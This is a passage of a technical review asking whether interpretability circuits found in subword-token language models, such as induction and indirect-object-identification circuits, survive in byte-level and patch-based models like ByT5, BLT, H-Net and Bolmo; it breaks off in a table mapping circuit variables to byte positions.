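# Byte-level and tokenizer-free language models as a test of whether discovered mechanisms depend on tokenization

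## Tokens, bytes and circuits

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It receives the text as a sequence of numbers, and its designers choose what unit of text each number represents. In most models the unit is the subword token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary that is usually a word or part of a word. A smaller group of models has no such vocabulary and reads the bytes in which computers store text, each of which has one of 256 values. Some of these models keep one position per byte throughout the network, while others group the bytes into larger patches for most of the computation.

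Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, have described many small mechanisms in language models, including ones for copying repeated text, joining the pieces of a word, inflection and addition. Most of these descriptions come from models that read subword tokens, so a mechanism that seems general to language models may depend on the subword vocabulary. Researchers can test this by looking for the same mechanism in byte-level models, which have no such vocabulary. Few have done so directly, so much of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

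### How text becomes a sequence

The usual way to build a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which began as a compression method that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with an unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to words. The procedure starts from single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It then repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It never joins symbols across a word boundary, and the number of merges is the only setting to choose.

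Suppose a toy text contains "hat" six times, "that" four times, "ham" three times and "hats" twice. The pair h–a is the most frequent, with 15 occurrences, so the first merge creates "ha". The most frequent pair is then "ha" followed by "t", with 12 occurrences, so the second merge creates "hat". The third merge joins "hat" to the end-of-word mark, a pair that occurs 10 times. The six starting symbols and three merges make a vocabulary of nine. The word "hat" is now one unit, "that" is "t" plus the same unit, and "hats" is "hat" plus "s" plus the end mark. The procedure chooses merges only by frequency, so the split of "hats" matches its grammar by coincidence, and the split of "that" has no grammatical basis.

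Building a real vocabulary takes tens of thousands of merges, so common words become single tokens and rarer ones stay in pieces. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), a study of attention in Google's BERT model, reports that the tokenizer split only about 8% of the words in the study's data. Many later tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters, but the models that use them still take subword tokens as input, so this report does not count them as byte-level models.

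A byte-level model skips the merging. It takes the text in UTF-8, the standard encoding, which spends one byte on each basic English character and two to four on any other. Here is a short phrase in both forms, using the split of the surname that *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives for its tokenizer:

| "Mr Dursley" as | Sequence | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | Mr · D · urs · ley | 4 |
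| UTF-8 bytes | 77 114 32 68 117 114 115 108 101 121 | 10 |

Byte 32 is the space, which tokenizers often fold into the token that follows. Bytes also segment text, and not quite neutrally, since "e" is the single byte 101 while "é" is the pair 195 169. But this segmentation isn't tuned to word frequencies in a training text.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a subword model with a vocabulary of 49,152 entries and a byte model with a vocabulary of 256 to compare them. A typical subword covers about four bytes, so the byte model processed roughly four times as many positions for the same text.

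### Inside the model

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps one list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the sequence, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this to the vectors h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

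Both parts only add to a running total, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed.

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position t a head computes a query vector, and at each position s it computes a key vector and a value vector. The weight that position t gives to position s depends on how well query and key match:

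weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (query_t · key_s / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the softmax turns the scores computed from the queries and keys into positive weights that add up to 1. In a model that generates text from left to right, s can only be t or an earlier position. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and writes the sum into the residual stream at t.

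In a standard transformer, the MLP processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Changing the segmentation should therefore affect attention most, because it changes what each position contains and how many positions separate two pieces of text.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or features inside them, and its edges are the flow of information between nodes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the induction circuit, in which two heads copy repeated text. Suppose "Mr D urs ley" has appeared once and "Mr D" appears again. One head has already recorded at the first "urs" that "D" came before it. An induction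 head in a later layer uses that record to predict "urs".

### How researchers test a circuit

Observing that a head attends to a certain position does not show that the model depends on it. The main causal test is activation patching, which replaces an internal state with the one from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one. The experimenter checks whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the test for every component of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds components that process the landmark and ignores those that handle,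 say, English grammar.

Patching activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting the head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only the head in a run on random words does not bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does bring it back, because the neuron comes after the two words have been combined.

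Researchers usually report the result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

The effect of a patch is often measured by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. If the difference is −2 in the corrupted run, 4 in the normal run and 1 after the patch, the patch has recovered half the gap. The share recovered can also be above 1 or below 0. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change the interpretation of a result. This alone makes it hard to compare studies that patch different models with different metrics.

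Ablation is blunter because it removes everything a component carries. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and both versions can understate a component's role, since other heads sometimes take over when one is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss.

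A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its weaknesses. For circuits, the most important weakness is that a probe shows only that the information is present. If a probe on a byte-level model can tell where words end, we still don't know whether any head uses that information.

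### One position back, or one word back

The first head in the induction circuit is a previous-token head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe as copying information from the previous token into the next one. In a model that reads "the cat sat" as three tokens, such a head looks at "cat" when it is at "sat". It could be described as looking one position back or as finding the previous word, and both descriptions fit this example. If only 8% of words were split, as in the BERT data, the two descriptions would differ only inside those words.

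In a byte-level model, attending to the previous position is different from attending to the previous word. "The cat sat" takes eleven positions. At the last letter of "sat", the previous position holds the "a" of the same word, and the last letter of "cat" is four positions back. Another candidate is a head that gathers earlier pieces of the current word. It has nothing to gather in the token version, where each word is one token, but it does in the byte version.

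| What the head computes | Three tokens, at "sat" | Eleven bytes, at the last letter of "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| One position back | "cat" | the "a" of "sat" |
| Previous word | "cat" | a byte of "cat", perhaps the last |
| Earlier pieces of the same word | nothing to find | the "s" and "a" of "sat" |

These computations also need different mechanisms. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) constructs a head that looks back a fixed distance. Its query encodes the target position and its keys encode each position's number, so the symbols don't affect where the head looks. Such a head would work unchanged on bytes, but it would retrieve a letter instead of a word. A previous-word head on bytes cannot use a fixed distance. In "cat sat", the end of "cat" is two, three and four positions back from the three letters of "sat", so some part of the model has to work out where words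 begin and end.

Subword models already provide some evidence because they split some words. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* used a text full of the name Dursley to look for a head whose attention map is a steady diagonal one step below the main one, and found one in the first layer. A head that attends by position should produce this diagonal even within a name, with "ley" attending to "urs" and not to "Mr". Other heads seem to attend by word membership. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) identifies subword merging heads, through which later pieces of a word take in information from earlier pieces, and distinguishes them from previous-token heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists heads that attend only to earlier pieces of the current word.

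It is less certain how cleanly real heads fall into these classes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counted eight or nine strongly selective previous-token heads in each of three openly released models, and describes them as doing essentially nothing except attending one position back. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small four-layer model whose clearest previous-token head placed only around 60% of its attention on the previous token. That head also took part in attention to punctuation, line breaks and other syntactic boundaries. Ablating a single piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so the behaviour was not confined to one head.

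Bushnaq and colleagues scored their heads on random tokens as well as on ordinary text. Random tokens are a good control for grammar, but probably a weak one for dependence on tokenization, because many entries in a subword vocabulary are whole words, so the previous position still tends to hold the previous word.

The attention map also doesn't establish what a head is for. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) patched the attention output of layer 1 in Llama2-7B on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The patch closed 50.8% of the gap when the tokens were halves of one word, but only 6.2% when they were two ordinary words, as in "the cat". Attention in that layer carried information forward in both cases, but its effect was about eight times as large when the tokens formed a single word.

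There is little direct evidence from byte models. Wang and colleagues had a byte model copy strings of words with the spaces removed, and found that attention in the middle layers concentrated near the final bytes of the original words. This suggests that a byte model can have a position where the finished word is available, which a previous-word head would need. But the evidence is an attention pattern from a copying task, and the experiment did not look for a previous-word head.

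A proper test would compare "the cat sat" with "the dog sat" and patch the candidate head at the last letter of "sat". Even then, a head that attends strictly one position back could still deliver the previous word, because in the upper layers earlier heads may already have copied information about "cat" to the "a" in "sat". Researchers therefore need to know both where the head attends and what information it reads there.

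### Behaviour, algorithm, components

A claim about a mechanism can concern a model's behaviour, its algorithm or its components, and it helps to separate the three. The behaviour is which outputs the model gives for which inputs. The algorithm is which quantities it computes and in what order. The components are the parts that carry out the algorithm, such as a certain head in a certain layer. This division is close to one that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for information-processing systems in general, and which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. Marr's top level goes a little beyond behaviour, since it covers the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be.

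Models can match at one of these levels and differ at another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks that learn addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. Earlier analyses of such networks had reported circuits that seemed to conflict. The paper found that the circuits share one abstract algorithm, and it attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithm in different internal forms, and strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They judge the evidence for weak universality to be better.

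Tokenization can change a circuit's components without changing its behaviour or the outline of its algorithm, as the "Nobel Peace" circuit illustrates. A byte model could also write "Prize" after "Nobel Peace", one letter at a time. It could use the same basic algorithm, which fetches the previous word, combines it with the current one and looks up what follows. But its components would have to differ, because at the final "e" of "Peace" the previous position holds a "c", and the end of "Nobel" is six positions back. A head in the first layer could fetch only single letters from those positions, so the model would need to assemble the words first and fetch the previous one in a later layer.

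Conversely, a byte model might contain a head that matches the token model's previous-position head on every measure of attention but supplies the previous byte instead of the previous word. A researcher who compared only attention maps would report a successful replication and miss that the head no longer makes the same contribution to the prediction.

A claim that a mechanism is tokenizer-independent, meaning that it would still arise if the text were split differently, has to specify both the level of description and the range of segmentations it covers. For example, "the model completes familiar phrases" should hold under almost any segmentation. But "a first-layer head looks one position back and so supplies the previous word" fails even in a subword model, because at the second piece of a split word, the previous position holds the first piece of the same word.

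## Byte-level and patch-based models, and what replaces the tokenizer in each

A tokenizer splits text into units, which shortens the sequence. The model learns one vector for each unit in the vocabulary, so a common word reaches the first layer as a single vector that already represents the whole word. A byte-level model has to replace segmentation, shortening and whole-word vectors with something else or do without them. The candidates for testing circuits differ widely in which of these they replace and how, and some keep more of a vocabulary than the term "tokenizer-free" implies.

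### Flat models: ByT5, EvaByte and BYTE

In a flat byte model, which keeps one position per byte through all its layers, nothing outside the network marks where words begin and end. A well-known early example is Google's ByT5 family of models. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021), in *ByT5*, adapted mT5, a multilingual model with a subword vocabulary, to read bytes with as few changes as possible. They replaced the vocabulary with one vector for each of the 256 byte values and three more for special purposes such as padding. Like mT5, ByT5 has an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which writes the output. ByT5 learned by filling gaps in text that averaged 20 bytes, compared with three subword tokens for mT5.

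Dropping the vocabulary freed many parameters. At the Base size, the vocabulary's input and output matrices hold 66% of mT5's parameters, while the matching byte matrices hold 0.1% of ByT5's. Xue and colleagues used the freed parameters for wider layers. They also made the encoder three times as deep as the decoder, with 36 layers against 12 in the largest model, because this improved byte models at both classification and generation. They expected word representations to move from the vocabulary matrix into the layers, where related forms such as "book" and "books" could share them. The encoder would then hold a kind of lexicon, spread over its weights instead of stored one row per word.

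Test scores are consistent with this account. On GLUE, a set of English classification tasks, the smallest ByT5 scored 80.5 and the smallest mT5 75.6, while the largest ByT5 scored 90.1 and the largest mT5 90.7. Xue and colleagues suspect that small subword models waste capacity, because most of their parameters are in vocabulary rows that matter only when a particular token appears. Parameters in a small model therefore seem more useful in the layers than in the vocabulary, but showing that the encoder stores anything like words would take a probe or a patching experiment.

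ByT5 has another drawback for circuit research. Positions in its encoder can attend to later text as well as earlier text, as in BERT, whereas researchers found induction heads in models whose positions cannot attend to later text. A failure to find the same heads in the encoder could therefore come from this difference rather than from the use of bytes.

EvaByte, a 6.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, avoids this problem because it generates text from left to right. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) groups it with ByT5 among the models that replace subword tokens with bytes and keep most of the architecture unchanged. EvaByte's developers trained it from scratch, so it has no weights from a subword model either.

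The BYTE models of Wang and colleagues, which range from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, are also flat and started from random weights, but they add hash embeddings, an idea from the Byte Latent Transformer. At each position, the model looks up extra vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes in four tables of 32,768 rows each. Together the tables have 131,072 rows, well over twice the vocabulary size of the subword model in the same study.

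For the first 30% of training, BYTE also averages the vectors of every four consecutive bytes into one and predicts which four bytes come next, ignoring their order. It predicts single bytes for the remaining 70%. The four-byte groups don't necessarily match word boundaries, but they are about as long as a typical subword token. Wang and colleagues also trained versions without the hash embeddings, without the four-byte stage, and without either. Using the two methods together improved byte models more than subword models, perhaps because a subword vocabulary already provides part of what the methods add.

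BYTE's layers complicate a search for circuits because only one in four uses standard attention (seven of 28 in the 1B model). The others use Gated DeltaNet, which carries information forward in a running memory and includes a short convolution, a filter that mixes each position with the ones just before it. Wang and colleagues widened this filter from 4 positions in the subword model to 16 in the byte model, so each Gated DeltaNet layer can bring the preceding 15 bytes to the current position without any attention head. A researcher who looked only for previous-token heads might find none and wrongly conclude that the model never retrieves the previous byte or word.

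### BLT: boundaries from uncertainty

A flat model runs its large feed-forward layers on every byte, although most bytes are easy to predict. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once the model has written "M", the rest of "Mozart" is nearly certain. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Byte Latent Transformer* to argue for patches. Their model, BLT, is the most prominent patch-based model.

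Some models form patches using simple rules. MegaByte, an earlier model, starts a new patch after a fixed number of bytes, so it can split the same word differently depending on the word's position in the text. SpaceByte starts a new patch after each space or similar byte, which gives roughly one patch per word in English. But this rule works poorly for some languages and kinds of text, and it doesn't allow the patch size to be adjusted.

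BLT decides by uncertainty. Pagnoni and colleagues first train a second, much smaller byte model and use it to compute the entropy of each coming byte:

H(i) = − Σ over v of p(v | earlier bytes) · log p(v | earlier bytes)

Here v runs over the possible byte values and p is the small model's probability for each. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely bytes give an entropy of 1 bit and sixteen give 4 bits. If one byte has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A new patch starts at every byte whose entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. Pagnoni and colleagues also tried a rule that starts a patch where the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next.

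One of their examples is a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin." The entropy is above the threshold at the "G" of "George", since many names could follow "by". It is above the threshold again at "e", then stays below it to the end of the name. So "G" is one patch and "eorge R.R. Martin" is the next.

The patches then pass through BLT's three parts:

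1. The local encoder, a small transformer, gives each byte a vector and lets it draw on a fixed window of earlier bytes, which can reach back across patch boundaries. After each layer an attention step gathers the bytes into patches. The patch supplies the query, and only its own bytes supply keys and values. In this way "eorge R.R. Martin" becomes a single patch representation.
2. The global transformer, which does most of the computation, has one position per patch. A subword tokenizer that never merges across spaces would need at least three tokens for the author's name. The global transformer has two positions for it, and one of them holds a lone capital letter.
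3. The local decoder, again a small transformer, turns the result back into bytes. Here the bytes supply the queries, and the patches supply the keys and values.

According to *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), the decoder processes each byte in this last step using the global output for the previous patch, except the final byte of a patch, for which it uses that patch's own output. The "G" is the final byte of its patch, so the decoder uses the global output for that patch to predict "e". It then writes the rest of the name from the same output and the letters so far, without another step of the global transformer. The local decoder therefore spells out the name, although the global transformer may have already determined which name it is.

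Kallini and colleagues let BLT's local decoder keep generating past the patch boundary and had the full model check the extra bytes. This cut the estimated memory traffic of generation by up to 77% with no loss in task performance, so the decoder must often have predicted those bytes correctly. A researcher looking for a circuit in BLT should therefore use activation patching on the local parts as well as the global transformer, even though the global transformer most resembles an ordinary language model.

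BLT's boundaries do not come from a subword vocabulary, but they may still resemble subword boundaries. Kallini and colleagues give a rate of about one patch for every four bytes, which is close to the usual rate for subword tokens. Loss statistics are another reason to expect some agreement. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on each byte of text for various models. In BLT-1B, 59% of bytes carried less than 0.1 bits of loss and 6.6% carried more than 4 bits, and the flat BYTE-1B gave similar figures. When they averaged BYTE's losses over the spans of a subword tokenizer, the distribution closely matched that of their subword model. They conclude that tokenizers tend to join a hard-to-predict byte to its easy continuation, and entropy patching is designed to do much the same. Still, similar averages do not show that the boundaries fall in the same places, and in the example above the patches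 plainly differ from tokens.

BLT's boundaries also depend on context, unlike a tokenizer's. The entropy at a byte depends on the text before it, so a name that has already appeared should be easier to predict and may fall into fewer patches the second time. In any experiment on repeated text, the first and second occurrences of a word may therefore not line up patch by patch.

### Hash embeddings as a partial vocabulary

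Although BLT has no list of tokens, it does have trained vectors for strings of several bytes. For each position i, the model takes the last three bytes, the last four, and so on up to eight. A hash function turns each of these strings into a row number in a table of fixed size, and the model adds the vectors it finds there to the vector for the byte itself:

e(i) = x(i) + Σ for n = 3 to 8 of E_n[hash(last n bytes)]

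The result is divided by seven to keep its scale steady, then goes into the local encoder. At the final "t" of "the cat", the last three bytes are "cat", the last four are "cat" with the space before it, and the last seven are the whole phrase. The vector at "t" therefore contains a trained contribution for "cat" before the first layer runs, similar to what an entry for "cat" in a subword vocabulary would supply.

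The resemblance has limits. A tokenizer splits the text in one way, whereas BLT looks up overlapping strings at every byte, so the final "t" of "the cat" also gets a vector for "e cat". There are over a trillion possible five-byte strings, far more than the rows in any table, so unrelated strings share rows and the layers have to resolve the ambiguity. A word longer than eight bytes has no row for its full form. The tables affect only the input, since BLT still predicts single bytes.

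The hash embedding tables are still large. Minixhofer and colleagues count 4.53 billion parameters in BLT 1B, because its nominal size leaves out these tables. If the other parameters total about one billion, the tables hold roughly three quarters of the total. BLT 7B has 10.55 billion parameters with its tables included.

This weakens BLT, and to a lesser degree BYTE, as a test of how a network builds words from letters. If word identity can be read from an early layer, the lookup may be partly responsible. A researcher could zero the tables and check whether word identity is still readable, but a model trained with the tables might fail without them for reasons unrelated to word building. Comparing a model trained with the tables to one trained without them would be a cleaner test. Wang and colleagues trained such pairs to measure loss.

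### H-Net: boundaries learned with the rest

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025, has no separate model to place its boundaries. The network learns where to cut while it learns to predict text. As Minixhofer and colleagues describe the mechanism, a local encoder first gives each byte a vector that reflects its context. A boundary predictor then compares each byte with the one before it:

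p(t) = ½ · (1 − cos(W_q · e(t), W_k · e(t−1)))

W_q and W_k are learned matrices, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. p is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk (H-Net's name for a patch) begins where p exceeds a threshold. The model keeps one byte's vector to represent each chunk, processes the shortened sequence in its main network, and adds the result to the vectors of the individual bytes.

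A hard choice between cutting and not cutting is difficult to train because training makes small adjustments, and a small change in the boundary score p usually leaves the cut where it was. H-Net uses the boundary scores to smooth the main network's output, so that the scores themselves affect the prediction. It also treats the hard choice as if it varied smoothly when it computes the adjustments. Together, these methods allow prediction errors to move the boundaries.

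Because H-Net has no tokenizer to guide it, the units it learns might match morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested this in 18 languages. It compared each segmentation with the morpheme boundaries in annotated words and gave it an F1 score, which combines the share of cuts that are right with the share of true boundaries found. For "reaping", the cut "reap-ing" scores 1 and "rea-ping" scores 0, while "re-ap-ing" scores 0.67 because it finds the true boundary but adds a false one.

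H-Net scored below 0.1 in every language, and its pieces had almost nothing in common with the vocabularies of standard subword tokenizers. Vemula and Krishnamurthy conclude that H-Net gives up morphology for longer units that require less computation.

Low alignment could mean that H-Net cuts words in the wrong places, or that it seldom cuts inside words at all. The second seems more likely, because Vemula and Krishnamurthy also observe that H-Net mostly splits at whitespace and can put several words into one chunk. A model that leaves "reaping" whole misses every boundary inside it and scores 0. If an English H-Net does this, positions in its main network often represent whole words, much as they do in a subword model for common vocabulary. Its chunks would then be more like subword tokens than the tiny overlap suggests, since a two-word chunk counts as a complete mismatch even if both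 words are in the subword model's vocabulary.

These H-Nets had only about 3 million parameters, while the released ones have over a billion, and larger models may learn other units. Some of the statistics are also hard to reconcile. Vemula and Krishnamurthy report about five pieces per word for languages such as Tamil and Telugu, and pieces of about 17 characters for non-Latin scripts. If these measures have their usual meaning, words would be about 85 characters long. The whitespace observation may therefore hold for English but not for other languages.

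Learned boundaries can follow morphemes. The same study trained a subword segmental language model, which considers every way to cut a word and learns which ones help prediction. It scored about 0.5 in English and 0.65 in Hindi. But this model started with a list of the 10,000 most frequent words and could not form pieces longer than five characters, so it had to cut longer words somewhere, which H-Net does not have to do.

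### Bolmo: a subword model converted to bytes

A byteified model is a trained subword model that has been converted to read and write bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo 7B this way from Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They argue that byte models trained from scratch cannot keep up with the constant improvements in data and training that subword models receive. Bolmo inherits Olmo's main network, so it benefits from those improvements for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

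Pagnoni and colleagues had already initialised a BLT from a subword model, and Hwang, Wang and Gu had converted one into an H-Net. A BLT or H-Net may therefore have started from a subword model's weights, but all the BLT and H-Net models that Minixhofer and colleagues used for comparison were trained from scratch.

Like H-Net, Bolmo has local parts around a large global network. The global network is Olmo 3's stack of transformer layers. The local encoder and decoder are new, and the encoder has one layer while the decoder has four. Each is an mLSTM layer, a recurrent layer that processes bytes in order and updates a memory as it goes. These recurrent layers contain no attention heads of the kind that circuit researchers describe, so any such head in Bolmo is in the layers inherited from Olmo 3.

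The old vocabulary also survives in the input. At each byte, the model adds two vectors:

e(i) = byte vector + vector of the longest subword token that ends at byte i

At the "o" of "Hello", for instance, Bolmo can add the vector that Olmo 3 learned for the whole word. This draws on a tokenizer more directly than BLT's hash embeddings do, because the vectors belong to actual tokens and come from a subword model. Minixhofer and colleagues found that a larger local encoder could generally match the performance without these vectors, but they kept them because looking up a vector takes less compute than running more layers.

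The conversion had two stages. The first used 9.8 billion tokens of text and kept the global layers frozen while the new parts learned to imitate Olmo 3. The boundary predictor learned to cut where Olmo's tokenizer cuts. The local encoder learned to produce patch vectors with the same effect as Olmo's token vectors. Minixhofer and colleagues compared the results after the first four global layers rather than the vectors themselves, because two similar vectors can lead to different results in later layers. The local decoder learned to give each token's bytes, taken together, the same probability that Olmo 3 gave the token.

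The second stage trained all the weights, including the global ones, on a further 39.3 billion tokens, or about 173 billion bytes. The main aim was now to predict the next byte, but the training still rewarded the boundary predictor for copying the tokenizer.

Copying a tokenizer is difficult because where it ends a token can depend on the text that follows. In an example from Minixhofer and colleagues, a token may end after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", although the two texts are identical up to the "r". Similarly, a predictor that reads only backwards has no way to detect at the "r" of "flowerbed" that a second word is about to start. If it marks the boundary only after reading the "b", it may form the patch "flowerb". Bolmo's predictor compares each byte with the following one instead of the preceding one, so it can use one byte of lookahead when it reads a prompt. When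 the model generates text, there is no following byte yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with whether a boundary comes after it. This doubles the number of possible outputs from 256 to 512.

When it could see one byte ahead, the predictor agreed with the tokenizer on more than 99% of bytes. At about 4.4 bytes per token, that is less than one wrong decision in roughly 23 tokens. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, also compared Bolmo's boundaries with the tokenizer's and found that they barely differ. This result is preliminary and comes from a short position paper that gives no figure, but it is consistent with Minixhofer and colleagues' findings and with the training objective. The patches in Bolmo's global layers are therefore close to the tokens those layers originally learned to process.

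Another experiment suggests that the layers themselves changed little. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the weights of the base Olmo 3 model from those of a version trained further to follow instructions, then added the difference to the corresponding layers of Bolmo. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Bolmo's score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, against 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. Weight changes learned on subword tokens still worked after the conversion to bytes. One benchmark score doesn't prove that any particular circuit survived, but a circuit found in Bolmo's global layers may well come from Olmo 3.

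Minixhofer and colleagues also converted the smaller OLMo 2 1B into versions with longer patches by training the boundary predictor on only some of the tokenizer's boundaries. Merging the most frequent neighbouring tokens worked better than merging by entropy, perhaps because it stayed closest to what the original model had learned. Haltiuk proposes retraining a converted model's boundaries while holding its next-byte predictions steady. If that works, researchers could check whether a circuit persists when the segmentation changes but the model is otherwise nearly the same.

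### What remains of the subword vocabulary

Researchers can already study most of these models. Xue and colleagues released ByT5 in five sizes with code and data, and Minixhofer and colleagues list EvaByte, BLT and H-Net as models with open weights. They describe Bolmo as fully open, with public weights, data and code. Olmo 3 is open too, so researchers can examine the same layers before and after conversion. BYTE is the exception for now, since Wang and colleagues' reproducibility statement lists configurations and training and evaluation settings, but no weights.

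The table below runs from the least subword structure to the most, though the order in the middle is a matter of judgment. BYTE and H-Net could change places depending on the mechanism under study, because BYTE has a partial vocabulary without boundaries and H-Net has only boundaries. BYTE's lookup tables are the greater concern for word building, while H-Net's chunks matter more for a mechanism that depends on how many positions separate two words.

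| Model | Input vectors | Boundaries | Origin of weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | Single bytes | None | From scratch | Yes, five sizes |
| EvaByte | Single bytes | None | From scratch | Yes, 6.5B |
| BYTE | Bytes plus hashed strings of 5 to 8 bytes | None, apart from four-byte groups early in training | From scratch | None listed |
| H-Net | Single bytes | Learned with the network; mostly at whitespace in small models | From scratch | Yes, 1.3B and 1.6B |
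| BLT | Bytes plus hashed strings of 3 to 8 bytes | Set by the entropy of a small byte model | From scratch in the 1B and 7B models compared here | Yes, 1B and 7B |
| Bolmo | Bytes plus the subword vectors of the original model | Trained to copy the original tokenizer | Global layers from a subword model | Yes, 1B and 7B, with data and code |

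## Restating a circuit for bytes and choosing matched models

Researchers usually describe a circuit partly by the positions where its heads act, such as the second occurrence of a name or the last word of the prompt. In a byte-level model, a name occupies several positions, so this description no longer identifies a single place to test. A researcher has to state what each part of the circuit computes, decide which bytes could hold the result, and find an output measure that works for both byte-level and token-based models. The comparison also needs two models that differ in little besides how they segment text.

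The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is one of the most thoroughly studied circuits in a language model. Nearly every part of its description relies on names being single tokens, so it shows what restating a circuit for bytes involves.

### A circuit built around single-token names

An IOI prompt stops just before the final name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, predicts this name. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using only single-token names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026),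 a later study of the same model, chose IOI partly because a one-token answer is easy to score.

The circuit has 26 heads, and its main path has three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and send later heads a signal that steers them away from both mentions of him.
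3. Name mover heads also work at "to". With John suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The induction circuit is a second way to carry out the first step. A previous-token head records at "went" that "John" came before it, and an induction head uses this record at the second "John". The remaining heads either take over when the name movers fail or make the right answer less likely.

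To check that name movers copy names, Wang, Variengien and colleagues took the internal state at a name's position, passed it through a name mover head's weights, and converted the result into scores for output tokens. The original name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This check can't be used unchanged on a byte model, because the model has no single output for "Mary".

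### From tokens to variables

The algorithm itself can be described without referring to tokens. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other, so its main variables are the repeated name and the remaining name.

GPT-2 small also seems to track the repeated name's position. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal from the S-inhibition heads mostly steers the name movers away from either the first or the second name in the opening clause. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits a formula that predicts the logit difference from a position signal, with a weight of 2.005, and a signal for the name itself, with a weight of 0.768.

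A byte model could also represent whether a name comes first or second. With single-token names, this variable is hard to distinguish from a count of positions, because the second name always has the same position in a given template. The distinction is easier to test with bytes, because replacing "Mary" with "Christopher" shifts everything after it by seven positions but leaves the order of the names unchanged.

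Each variable then needs a location in the byte sequence:

| Quantity | Position in GPT-2 small | Candidate positions in a byte model |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | The second "John" | All four letters, the final "n", or the space after it |
| The record that "John" came before | "went" | The space after the first "John", or a letter of "went" |
| The remaining name | "Mary" | All four letters, or the final "y" |
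| The choice of answer | "to" | The space after "to", then each letter of the answer |

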